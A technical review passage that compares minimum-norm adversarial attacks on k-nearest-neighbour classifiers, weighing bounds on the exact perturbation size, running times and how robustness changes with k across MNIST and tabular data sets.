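### Telling 3 from 5

Sitawarin and Wagner tested their 2020 gradient attack on the MNIST digits 3 and 5. They used 1,000 training images of each digit, kept all 784 pixels and measured perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. They attacked 200 test images, 100 of each digit, including any the classifier already got wrong. They ran the attack on a computer with an Intel i7-6850K processor and an NVIDIA 1080 Ti graphics card.

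| Attack | Mean change | Ratio to ε* | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact region-based | 2.475 | 1.00 | 30 hours |
| Approximate region-based | 2.475 | 1.00 | 2 hours |
| Gradient attack of 2020 | 2.748 | 1.11 | 5 minutes |
| Gradient attack of 2019 | 3.434 | 1.39 | 1 minute |

The approximate region-based attack searched 50 regions per input instead of 1,000. It can never find a shorter change than the exact attack, and the mean length of the changes was the same for both, so it must have found essentially the minimum for every input.

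The new gradient attack cut the old one's excess over the minimum norm by about 70 per cent. The old attack may have done worse partly because Sitawarin and Wagner designed it for classifiers that use cosine distance. Its sigmoid is harder to use with Euclidean distances, which have a much wider range.

Different pixel limits, rather than a failure of the gradient search, may explain part of the remaining 11 per cent. The gradient attack keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, but the convex programs Yang and colleagues published don't limit pixel values. If Sitawarin and Wagner ran those programs unchanged, the exact attack solved an easier problem.

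### Why the gaps differ between studies

The straight-line attack has almost nothing to tune, so it gives the clearest comparison. Its excess over the exact minimum was 24 to 28 per cent in ℓ2 on full-size images, but over 100 per cent on most of the data sets where Yang and colleagues measured changes in ℓ∞. The different norm is one likely reason for this gap.

Suppose the input coincides with a same-class point at the origin, and the only other-class point is (3, 1, 1, 1). A change δ reaches the bisector between the two points when 3δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄ = 6. The straight-line attack moves the input towards the other-class point and reaches the bisector at (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is the shortest possible change in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, this change has size 1.5, which is 50 per cent larger than necessary, because increasing every coordinate by 1 also reaches the bisector.

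In general, if w is the difference between the two points, the ratio for ℓ∞ in this situation is

(‖w‖∞ × ‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂².

This equals 1 only if all the nonzero coordinates of w have the same size. An ℓ∞ attack should spread the change evenly over the features, and moving in a straight line towards a training point rarely does this. Gradient attacks also generally do poorly at finding minimum ℓ∞ changes, which is why Sitawarin and Wagner tested only ℓ2 changes.

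Tuning probably matters more for the soft nearest-neighbour attack. Yang and colleagues fixed its bandwidth at 1 for all nine data sets. With two features between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two points is at most 2, so even the farthest training point has at least e⁻², or 13.5 per cent, of the weight of a point at distance zero. The substitute therefore averages over nearly the whole data set. Distances between full-size MNIST images are much larger, so the same bandwidth would favour the nearest points far more strongly.

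PCA changes both the number of features and what the attacker can control. An attack on the 25 combinations changes them directly, and a change of 0.07 in one of them is not equivalent to the same change in a pixel's brightness, so the attack sizes are not comparable with those for full images. The ratios are easier to compare, but the studies differ in norm, dimension and tuning, so they can't show how much each contributes.

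The exact distances also depend on the task. The mean ε* was 1.491 for classifying all ten digits with the full MNIST training set, but 2.475 for distinguishing 3 from 5 with 2,000 training images. The attacker has fewer points to aim for when there is only one other class.

Limits on pixel values have a smaller effect. Adding them raised the mean lower bound for Voráček and Hein's prototype classifier from 1.86 to 1.96. For 1-NN on MNIST, Voráček and Hein certify at least 78.3 per cent of digits against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, while Wang and colleagues' exact figure, without pixel limits, is 72.9 per cent. The limits may explain this difference too.

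All the ratios in these studies compare averages over inputs, so an attack with a ratio of 1.1 could find perturbations 10 per cent longer than the minimum on every input, or find the minimum on most inputs and perturbations far longer than that on a few.

### Exact methods can differ in speed by a factor of hundreds

Exact methods give the same answer, so they differ only in running time. Sitawarin and colleagues timed three of them on a cluster with 128 AMD processor cores and no graphics cards. The times are in seconds:

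| Data set | Training points | Features | Wang and colleagues | GeoAdEx | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 490 | 14 | 2 | 17 | 72 |
| Diabetes | 568 | 8 | 2 | 15 | 66 |
| Fourclass | 662 | 2 | 25 | 39 | 59 |
| Covtype | 2,000 | 54 | 10 | 38 | 7,186 |
| Gaussian | 10,000 | 20 | 159 | 476 | 9,109 |
| T-shirt or shirt | 12,000 | 25 | 333 | 19,307 | 18,461 |
| Letters | 15,000 | 16 | 78 | 7,450 | 34,997 |

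Wang and colleagues' method is the fastest on every data set, and about 450 times as fast as Yang and colleagues' on Letters. The difference in implementation should, if anything, favour Yang and colleagues' method, because only their code ran explicitly in parallel and used compiled extensions.

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the difference to the solver, because greedy coordinate ascent exploits the sparsity of the multipliers and Gurobi does not. A test by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They used a tenth of the MNIST training set and kept the same sorting and screening but changed the solver. Greedy coordinate ascent was more than 60 times as fast as the three standard solvers.

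The solver cannot fully explain the differences in running time, because GeoAdEx also uses greedy coordinate ascent and still took 95 times as long as Wang and colleagues' method on Letters, and slightly longer than Yang and colleagues' on T-shirts and shirts. GeoAdEx has to search outward through cells that keep the original label. With one neighbour, it considers the bisectors between each cell's training point and all the others.

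The number and size of the programs also matter. Letters has 26 classes, and if they are about equally large, the full region-based attack has about 14,400 programs per input, each with 14,999 constraints. Wang and colleagues' programs have about 580 constraints each, and screening removes most of them before the solver starts. On MNIST, with inputs run one at a time, sorting the candidates beforehand cut the mean time per input from 36.7 to 8.3 seconds.

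The 30 hours for the digits 3 and 5 also come from solving every program. Sitawarin and Wagner report this total for 100 inputs, or about 100,000 programs at roughly one second each. A long running time for one exact implementation is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with k = 1 needs a heuristic.

### Judging classifiers and defences by exact distances

For ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST, Wang and colleagues found an exact error of 27.1 per cent for 1-NN, compared with 81.7 per cent for a small neural network under attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the errors were 78.3 per cent for 1-NN and 81.9 per cent for the network. However, the network had no defence, and Voráček and Hein list networks trained for certified robustness that keep about 93 per cent accuracy on MNIST for changes of up to 0.3.

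Exact distances also give a firm test of defences, because no stronger attack can overturn the measured gains. Yang and colleagues removed as few training points as possible so that any two remaining points with different labels were at least 0.6 apart in ℓ∞. This defence, called adversarial pruning, raised the mean ε* on all nine data sets, by factors of 1.2 to 4.7. For T-shirts and shirts, the mean rose from 0.029 to 0.075, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80 to 76.5 per cent. Adversarial training, which here meant adding attacked copies of the training points, made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine data sets.

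Exact distances also provide a check on other published figures. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, report that 1-NN classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits keep an average accuracy of 85 per cent against ℓ2 changes of up to 8.4. For 3 against 5, the exact mean ε* is 2.475, so fewer than 30 per cent of the inputs can have an ε* of 8.4 or more, since a larger share would raise the mean above 2.475. For 0 against 8, the class-mean attack, though weak, needs an average change of 5.28, so at most 63 per cent of the inputs can have an ε* that large.

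Hagai and Weiss average over all 45 pairs of digits, so results from two pairs do not strictly disprove their figure, but it is probably much too high. Even if their ℓ∞ results on MNIST are correct, they favour adversarial training. At a perturbation size of 0.3, 1-NN kept 79.4 per cent accuracy, while networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that they tuned for each pair, kept 97.1 per cent under attack.

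### What one neighbour cannot show about several

One neighbour is an unusually easy case for most of these attacks. With several neighbours, the approximate region-based attack can no longer reach every cell, so its near-perfect ratios for k = 1 are weak evidence of its accuracy for larger k.

The one-program attack needs only one point from another class, and the nearest is usually a good guess. QP-greedy, its counterpart for several neighbours, involves more choices, so its first guess is less likely to be good.

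Setting k = 1 helps the 2020 gradient attack in a different way. The attack then uses only two guide samples, one from each class, and its hinge loss matches the 1-NN rule if there are two classes and the guides are up to date. For larger k, the loss does not match the k-NN rule.

The ranking of attacks for k = 1 may not hold for larger k. On the digits 3 and 5, the approximate region-based attack beats the 2020 gradient attack for k = 1 but loses to it for k = 3.

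## Experiments with several neighbours, where attacks are mostly compared with one another

With several neighbours, researchers have rarely had exact values of ε* to test attacks against, so they compare attacks with one another. A minimum-norm attack returns an upper bound on the true minimum, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes for gradient attacks, so the attack that finds the smallest changes gives the tightest bound. The comparison also gives a lower bound on the error of the weaker attack. If one attack needs a mean change of 3 and another needs 2 on the same inputs, the first is at least 50 per cent above the true mean minimum, while the second may be exact or may also be far above it.

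Only a lower bound on the minimum change can limit how far the best attack's result is above that minimum. Wang and colleagues computed lower bounds for several tasks, and for one of them they also report the mean size of the change that attacks needed with up to nine neighbours.

### Lower and upper bounds for the digits 0 and 8

The classifiers had to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 8 apart. Wang and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified digits and report these mean ℓ2 sizes:

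| k | Lower bound | QP-greedy | Straight line to a cluster | Straight line to the class mean | QP-greedy divided by lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 2.894 | 5.282 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 3.718 | 5.241 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 3.903 | 5.205 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 4.085 | 5.191 | 1.66 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 4.173 | 5.176 | 1.73 |

The paper calls both the lower bounds and the QP-greedy results "tight". This is fair for one neighbour, where QP-greedy is at most 10 per cent above the minimum on average. For k = 3 it could be up to 39 per cent above. "Tight" is the wrong word for k = 9, where QP-greedy could be up to 73 per cent above the minimum, and a mean ε* of 2.2 and one of 3.7 would both fit the results.

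At least one of the two bounds must get looser as k grows, but these figures don't show which. QP-greedy's changes are 17 per cent shorter than those of the straight-line attack for k = 3, but only 9 per cent shorter for k = 9. This hints that QP-greedy is at least partly responsible, although the difference may also have shrunk because the straight-line attack became tighter.

### Region-based attack against simpler attacks

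Yang and colleagues tested their approximate region-based attack on 3-NN classifiers, with the same nine data sets and ℓ∞ norm as in their tests with one neighbour. It searched up to 50 regions for each of 100 correctly classified inputs. The last column divides the mean change of the best rival by that of the region-based attack:

| Data set | Region-based | Straight line | Label queries | Soft nearest neighbour | Best rival's ratio |
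|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.278 | 0.719 | 0.391 | 0.464 | 1.41 |
| Cancer | 0.204 | 0.329 | 0.376 | 0.394 | 1.61 |
| Covtype | 0.108 | 0.200 | 0.259 | 0.280 | 1.85 |
| Diabetes | 0.078 | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.191 | 1.67 |
| T-shirt or shirt | 0.051 | 0.129 | 0.169 | 0.202 | 2.53 |
| Dress or sandal | 0.094 | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.266 | 2.49 |
| Fourclass | 0.096 | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.134 | 1.05 |
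| Halfmoon | 0.096 | 0.105 | 0.132 | 0.115 | 1.09 |
| Digit 1 or 7 | 0.097 | 0.221 | 0.261 | 0.269 | 2.28 |

The region-based attack finds smaller perturbations than the three other attacks on every data set, by a narrow margin on the two with only two features and by a factor of more than two on the images. But those three attacks had already done badly with one neighbour, so this result shows little about how close the region-based attack comes to ε*. The comparison includes neither QP-greedy nor the gradient attack of 2020.

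As printed, the method also selects nearby training points by their training labels. If the code did this without checking the final prediction, some of the changes may not be successful attacks, and the reported means would then be too small.

### The gradient attack overtakes it

Sitawarin and Wagner compared the region-based attack with their own gradient attacks on the digits 3 and 5, measuring changes in ℓ2. With one neighbour, the 2020 gradient attack needed changes 11 per cent longer than those of the region-based attack. With more neighbours, the order reversed:

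| k | Region-based | Gradient attack of 2020 | Gradient attack of 2019 | Time, region-based | Time, gradient attack of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.986 | 2.967 | 3.913 | 11 hours | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 3.247 | 3.091 | 3.976 | 44 hours | 5 minutes |

The difference for k = 3 is only 0.6 per cent, and Sitawarin and Wagner give no margins of error, so it is best treated as a tie. For k = 5, the gradient attack's changes are 4.8 per cent shorter. The gradient attack also keeps pixels within their valid range, which the published region-based programs do not, so it may have been solving a harder problem.

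The difference in time is much larger. The region-based attack still solved at most 50 programs per input, but each program had about three times as many constraints for k = 3 as for k = 1, and five times as many for k = 5. Its total time rose from 2 hours to 11 and then 44, growing much faster than the number of constraints. The gradient attack took about five minutes for each k. Part of this advantage comes from the graphics card, which speeds up gradient descent but which the convex solver did not use.

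This result is consistent with the earlier one because Yang and colleagues measured changes in ℓ∞, where gradient attacks generally do poorly, and their soft nearest-neighbour attack is a much cruder gradient method. Among the attacks compared for k = 3 in ℓ∞, the region-based attack still finds the smallest changes.

### GeoAdEx on seven data sets

The broadest comparison comes from Sitawarin and colleagues, who tested GeoAdEx against three other attacks for k = 3, 5 and 7: the 2020 gradient attack, the approximate region-based attack, and Wang and colleagues' attack, which solves optimisation problems for clusters of other-class points. Sitawarin and colleagues ran all four attacks on 100 random test inputs from each of seven data sets, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits into training and test data.

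The approximate version of GeoAdEx ran with its usual settings (m = 20 and 100 seconds per input). For facets that lead to a new label, it used the full set of training points, so the changes it found were valid attacks. The other attacks ran from their published code with default settings.

The gradient attack was the best of the three rivals on every data set and for every k. These are its mean ℓ2 changes beside those of GeoAdEx:

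| Data set | GeoAdEx, k = 3 | Gradient, k = 3 | GeoAdEx, k = 5 | Gradient, k = 5 | GeoAdEx, k = 7 | Gradient, k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.3646 | 0.4242 | 0.4608 | 0.4748 | 0.5134 | 0.5110 |
| Covtype | 0.1448 | 0.1931 | 0.1856 | 0.2281 | 0.2153 | 0.2528 |
| Diabetes | 0.0786 | 0.1055 | 0.1021 | 0.1215 | 0.1202 | 0.1259 |
| Fourclass | 0.1073 | 0.1079 | 0.1066 | 0.1087 | 0.1109 | 0.1129 |
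| Gaussian | 0.0426 | 0.0442 | 0.0401 | 0.0463 | 0.0425 | 0.0463 |
| Letters | 0.1091 | 0.1128 | 0.1130 | 0.1134 | 0.1151 | 0.1127 |
| T-shirt or shirt | 0.1509 | 0.1554 | 0.1632 | 0.1648 | 0.1692 | 0.1662 |

On average, GeoAdEx reduced the mean change by 11 per cent for k = 3, 8 per cent for k = 5 and 4 per cent for k = 7. Most of this reduction comes from three data sets. For k = 3, the reduction was 25 per cent on Covtype and Diabetes and 14 per cent on Australian, but no more than 4 per cent on any of the other four.

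The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the two attacks are separate in only six of the 21 comparisons: Australian, Covtype and Diabetes for k = 3, and Covtype, Diabetes and Gaussian for k = 5. For k = 7, the intervals overlap on every data set. Overlap does not rule out a difference, especially if both attacks ran on the same splits. Comparing the attacks on each split would be a sharper test, but the paper reports only an interval for each attack.

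For k = 7, GeoAdEx did slightly worse than the gradient attack on Australian, Letters and the shirts, by about 2 per cent or less on each. GeoAdEx starts with a run of the gradient attack and returns that result if its search finds nothing shorter, so the search can't have caused these losses. They must come from differences between the two runs of the gradient attack, such as their settings, random noise or data splits. The results suggest that the search added little on these data sets.

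The other two rivals were further behind. This table gives their mean changes as multiples of GeoAdEx's:

| Data set | Cluster-based, k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | Region-based, k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Covtype | 1.47 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| Diabetes | 1.48 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.79 | 1.67 |
| Fourclass | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
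| Gaussian | 1.94 | 2.98 | 3.69 | 2.67 | 4.43 | 5.19 |
| Letters | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| T-shirt or shirt | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.38 |

The cluster-based attack beats the region-based one in all 21 cases. GeoAdEx's changes are upper bounds on ε*, so the ratios to the true minimum are at least as large as the ratios to GeoAdEx's changes, apart from sampling error. The region-based attack is therefore at least 13 per cent above the minimum on every data set, although it was within about 4 per cent with one neighbour.

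QP-greedy could account for much of the gap between the bounds for the digits 0 and 8, because an attack of the same kind can find perturbations much longer than the minimum when k is 5 or 7. But that attack's perturbations were only 4 to 7 per cent longer than GeoAdEx's on Fourclass, where the classes are almost perfectly separable, and the digits 0 and 8 may be more like Fourclass than Gaussian.

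### Overlapping classes

The Gaussian dataset, the extreme case in the last table, consists of random points from two normal distributions in 20 dimensions. Their centres are so close together that the 3-NN classifier is only 66 per cent accurate. Sitawarin and colleagues suspected that this overlap gave GeoAdEx its advantage, and tested this by moving the centres apart.

They measure the separation of the classes by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each class, they take the divergence from that class to the most similar other class, and then average the results:

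(1/c) Σᵢ min KL(Dᵢ‖Dⱼ), with the minimum over all j ≠ i,

where c is the number of classes and Dᵢ is the distribution of class i. They call this quantity "class closeness", but it is smaller when the classes are closer. For two clouds with unit variance and centres at α and −α on one axis, it equals 2α².

The experiment used k = 5 and seven values of α from 0.3 to 1.5. The best possible classifier would be right 62 per cent of the time at the lowest value and 93 per cent at the highest. GeoAdEx's lead grew as the clouds were placed closer together, and Sitawarin and colleagues report an advantage of up to fivefold.

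That factor depends on which attack GeoAdEx is compared with. In the table, at the default separation of α = 0.5, the region-based attack's changes were 4.43 times as long as GeoAdEx's and the cluster-based attack's were 2.98 times as long, but the gradient attack's were only 15 per cent longer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the two attacks based on convex programs do badly when classes overlap, but weaker evidence that GeoAdEx is much better than every alternative.

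The geometry makes this plausible. Where classes overlap, many inputs have a divided vote, and replacing one neighbour can change the label. The nearest adversarial cell may then be very close, which favours a search that starts at the input over one that starts at training points from other classes.

Sitawarin and colleagues found a similar pattern on the real data sets for k = 3. GeoAdEx's lead over the two attacks based on convex programs was largest where the estimated KL divergence was small, as on Diabetes. But the data sets also differ in size, dimension and number of classes, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

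Yang and colleagues used the region-based attack to evaluate adversarial pruning for 3-NN as well. Pruning increased the mean size of the changes the attack found on all nine data sets, by factors of 1.13 to 3.31. Adversarial training reduced it on eight of them.

Such factors here compare two upper bounds, rather than exact distances as with one neighbour, and the attack may not be equally tight before and after pruning. If it is looser when classes overlap, it overestimates the robustness of the original classifier more than that of the pruned one, so the true benefit of pruning is larger than reported. This is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require lower bounds.

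### Distance against running time

GeoAdEx's main disadvantage is its running time. Sitawarin and colleagues give these times in seconds:

| Data set | Gradient | Region-based | Cluster-based | GeoAdEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 654 | 8 | 361 | 3,351 |
| Covtype | 1,225 | 925 | 363 | 727 |
| Diabetes | 465 | 9 | 128 | 1,987 |
| Fourclass | 336 | 7 | 129 | 1,424 |
| Gaussian | 811 | 599 | 226 | 2,525 |
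| Letters | 3,372 | 1,555 | 259 | 4,030 |
| T-shirt or shirt | 972 | 2,151 | 272 | 6,427 |

The paper reports exactly the same running times for k = 3, 5 and 7, down to the margins of error. These are very unlikely to be separate measurements, so they cannot show how running time grows with k.

The running times in the table also contradict the paper's text, which says the gradient attack is always the fastest. In the table, it is slower than the cluster-based attack on every data set. The conference version by Sitawarin and colleagues repeats the claim but omits the times, so it can't be used to check whether the text or the table is wrong. The experiments ran without graphics cards, which puts the gradient attack at a disadvantage. The five minutes reported by Sitawarin and Wagner may better indicate its speed on suitable hardware.

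On Covtype, GeoAdEx takes less total time than the gradient attack, even though its total includes an initial run of that attack. If both figures are right, the initial run must have used faster settings, which would also help explain why GeoAdEx did worse than the full gradient attack for k = 7.

In a separate, fairer comparison on Australian, Covtype and Diabetes, Sitawarin and colleagues varied each attack's settings and plotted its mean change against its total running time. They gave the two attacks based on convex programs more regions or clusters to search, and the gradient attack more steps and more frequent updates. For GeoAdEx, they varied m and the time limit.

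With about one second per input, at least one competing attack was faster than GeoAdEx and gave a tighter upper bound on the minimum perturbation on Australian and Diabetes. With more time, GeoAdEx's mean perturbation was smaller than that of the best competing attack by 10 per cent on Australian, 15 per cent on Covtype and 20 per cent on Diabetes. A longer time limit always improved GeoAdEx's results but did little or nothing for the other attacks. GeoAdEx is therefore the better choice for finding the tightest upper bound on data sets of this size if it can be left to run, and one of the other attacks is better when time is short.

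The choice of m has a less predictable effect. These are the numbers of inputs, out of 100, on which GeoAdEx reached its time limit:

| m | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 41 | 21 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Covtype | 24 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The counts are lowest at intermediate values of m. They measure only whether the search finished, not how close it came to ε*.

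The initial gradient attack matters most on Covtype and Fourclass. Without it, the running time for k = 3 doubled on Covtype and quadrupled on Fourclass, where the number of inputs that reached the time limit rose from 4 to 43.

### Does a larger k make the classifier more robust?

In most of these experiments, attacks make larger changes to the input as k grows. The classifier may become more robust, because a single nearby point from another class can decide the label when k = 1, but when k = 7 other neighbours must vote the same way. The attacks may also get worse, because they have more sets of neighbours to choose from.

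On Gaussian, the second explanation accounts for nearly all of the increase. From k = 3 to k = 7, the mean change nearly doubled for both attacks based on convex programs, from 0.0825 to 0.1570 for the cluster-based attack and from 0.1138 to 0.2204 for the region-based one. GeoAdEx's mean was almost the same at both values of k, 0.0426 and 0.0425, so successful changes of the same average size still existed at k = 7. Anyone who relied on the first two attacks would have wrongly concluded that the larger k made the classifier much more robust.

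On Australian, Covtype and Diabetes, by contrast, all four attacks needed larger changes for k = 7. GeoAdEx's mean change rose by 41, 49 and 53 per cent respectively. Part of this increase may reflect a larger true minimum, but GeoAdEx's results probably also moved further above that minimum. Its lead over the gradient attack on Diabetes shrank from 25 per cent to 5, as one would expect if more searches ran out of time and returned the initial result.

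Yang and colleagues' results for increasing k from 1 to 3 are just as hard to interpret. The region-based attack's mean change rose on all nine data sets, by between 7 and 123 per cent. The label-query attack's mean change rose by at most 30 per cent, and fell on two data sets. The region-based attack is almost exact for k = 1 but not for k = 3, so its increase overstates the gain in robustness. The label-query attack is far from the minimum even for k = 1, so its smaller increase is not a reliable measure of robustness either.

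On the digits 0 and 8, QP-greedy had to change the input 52 per cent more for k = 9 than for k = 1, but the attack that moves towards the class mean had to change it 2 per cent less. With only two classes, that attack follows the same line for every k, so increasing k did not move the boundary further away along that line. But the line reaches the boundary far from the input, and the nearest part of the boundary may have moved differently.

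Proving that robustness has increased requires a lower bound for the larger k that exceeds an upper bound for the smaller k. The results for 0 and 8 do not meet this condition, since the mean ε* is between 2.268 and 2.494 for one neighbour and between 2.183 and 3.786 for nine. Going from one neighbour to nine could therefore have lowered the mean by as much as 12 per cent or raised it by as much as 67 per cent.

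### Work since 2021

No later study seems to compare these attacks directly. Most recent work on the same minimisation problem comes from research on explanations, and Barceló and colleagues say there is little such research for k-NN. Their own experiments use one neighbour. The local search of Carrizosa and colleagues, which has a version for ordinary data without measurement errors, would be a natural comparison for the region-based attack. Both start from training points, but the local search then makes random moves, so it can reach cells that contain no training point.

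Contardo and colleagues solved problems exactly with 5 to 35 neighbours, but they ranked neighbours by ℓ1 distance and compared methods by solving time, so their results do not show how tight the Euclidean attacks are. Their model would be simpler with Euclidean neighbours. A training point xᵢ is within distance Δ of the altered input x when

‖xᵢ‖² − 2xᵢ·x ≤ Δ² − ‖x‖².

Replacing the whole right-hand side with one new variable makes the condition linear. The problem is then a convex quadratic program in which some variables must be 0 or 1, a form that standard solvers accept. The weak lower bounds that slowed the original model would probably remain, but Australian and Diabetes have only about 500 training points each, well within the range Contardo and colleagues tested.

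Fourclass and Halfmoon should be easier still. In the plane, n training points have fewer than (2k − 1)n order-k cells. For Fourclass, that means fewer than 3,310 cells for k = 3 and fewer than 8,606 for k = 7. An attacker could search all of them to find ε* for every test input, and then measure how far GeoAdEx and the gradient attack are from the minimum on at least one data set where they have already been compared.
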